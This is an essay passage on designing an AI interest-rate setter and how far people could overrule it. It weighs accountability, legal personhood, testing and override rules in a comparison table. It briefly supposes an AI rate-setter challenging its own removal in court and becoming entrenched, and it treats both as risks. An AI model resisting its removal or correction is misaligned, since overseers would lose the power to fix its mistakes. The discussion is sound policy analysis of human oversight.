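Someone who loses a job because interest rates stayed too high can blame the central bank's governors and the politicians who appointed them. If nobody could overrule an AI rate-setter, the finance minister could truthfully say he had no power to help. Politicians sometimes delegate to avoid blame, so some may find such a system attractive.

Pope Leo XIV warned AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could hide which people are responsible and leave anyone the systems harm facing "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. He was speaking at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute. Legal personhood would be one way to let an AI rate-setter challenge its own removal in court, but people harmed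 by its decisions might then have nobody else to sue. Letting the central bank's board challenge the removal instead would avoid this.

Pope Leo XIV also said that decisions affecting human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective human oversight. That list does not include interest rates, although they affect many people's livelihoods. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), the Italian text of the speech, he called for institutions that let people examine and challenge decisions about how AI is used, and obtain remedies for harm. A decision to appoint an AI rate-setter that nobody could ever overrule would not meet this requirement.

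The legislators who chose the system's aim would remain responsible for it, but after thirty years most of them would have left office. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that an AI system has only the legitimacy it borrows from the people and institutions that rely on it. If those people can no longer withdraw their consent, it is unclear whose authority the system acts on.

### What an AI system can promise and a board cannot

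Before appointing an AI system, a government could publish the system's instructions and test it on every month since 1950 and on thousands of invented crises. Nobody can test a human candidate this way. A government could also keep using the same system, whereas a board can't promise to decide the same way after its members change.

An AI system could also treat everyone alike. A regulator that sets prices for ten electricity companies may favour one that has powerful friends or might hire its officials. Outsiders could check an AI regulator for favouritism by swapping the companies' names and rerunning its decisions. Avoiding favouritism would matter more for regulators of individual companies than for a central bank, which sets one interest rate for the whole country.

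These benefits have limits. Tests cover only situations that someone thought of, and people can exploit a published rule. For example, if the rate-setter always cut interest rates when bank shares fell by a fifth, banks could take bigger risks because they would expect help. Someone would then need to change the rule. A government can publish a system's instructions, test it and apply it equally to everyone while keeping the power to overrule it.

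### A rate-setter that people can still overrule

The loss of credibility depends on when a change takes effect. Suppose wage agreements last a year and the government faces no obstacle to overruling the rate-setter except the law's requirements. The table compares several designs, with zero as the best inflation target.

| Design | Inflation that wage bargainers expect | How long a lender is protected | Time needed to correct a wrong aim |
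|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can overrule the system | 0 | Indefinitely | No correction possible |
| The system expires after ten years unless the legislature renews it a year ahead | 0 during the term | Until the term ends | Up to ten years |
| Two-thirds of the legislature can overrule it at once | 0.14%, if there is a 10% chance each year that they do so to inflate | As long as more than a third refuse | None if two-thirds agree |
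| A simple majority can overrule it after two years | 0 until the change takes effect | Two years | Two years |
| The legislature sets the target a year ahead | 0 if it chooses zero | One year | One year |
| A simple majority can overrule it at once | 2% | Not at all | None |

An expiry date does not weaken wage bargainers' trust during the term, because they learn whether the system will be renewed before they sign agreements that run past its expiry. The expiry date does more harm to someone lending for thirty years. If each renewal has a 50 percent chance of failing, and the government makes its own decisions after a failure, expected inflation averages 1 percent in the second decade and 1.5 percent in the third. On average, the final repayment would buy about a fifth less than if the system lasted all thirty years.

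The arrangement should also expire on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it, as the charter of the First Bank of the United States did. If ending it required a vote, it could continue through inaction. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, warns that short periods of entrenchment can turn into longer ones. The people who benefit from the system could use its first ten years to make renewal certain, and by then legislators might rely on the system's own forecasts when they vote.

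Requiring a two-thirds majority to overrule the system protects wage bargainers only if some legislators do not want surprise inflation. Suppose the governing party has 55 of 100 seats and wants a boom before an election. It needs 12 opposition votes, which it probably won't get, because a boom would help the governing party win. But 34 legislators can also block the correction of a mistake. If the system is keeping inflation too low, legislators who represent lenders may refuse to change it because lenders gain from the error.

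Delaying an override is better at separating the correction of mistakes from giving in to temptation. A two-year delay outlasts the wage agreements, so it removes the gain from surprise inflation. The government still has a reason to correct a wrong aim, because the correction will help for years afterwards. However, a 3-point error causes a loss of 9 over the two years of waiting.

Letting people choose the target works much the same way, provided they choose it before wage bargainers sign their agreements. If the legislature announces a new target a year ahead, it can respond to a change in voters' wishes without surprising anyone who has a one-year agreement.

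Some emergencies can't wait a year. In autumn 2025 a government shutdown kept American statisticians from collecting most of October's consumer prices, and a system that relied on those figures might have made a bad decision without them. A law could allow a public override that takes effect at once, lapses after a few weeks and, as Lohmann proposed, carries a penalty for the government large enough to discourage routine use.

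None of these designs both fully protects a thirty-year lender and lets voters correct a mistake quickly. But the lender can buy bonds whose payments rise with prices, which Britain and the United States already sell. If the legislature later raised the inflation target, the lender would lose little, and the government would have less to gain from raising it just to reduce its debts. The owner of a power station would need a different contract, such as a licence that guarantees compensation if the government changes how it sets prices.
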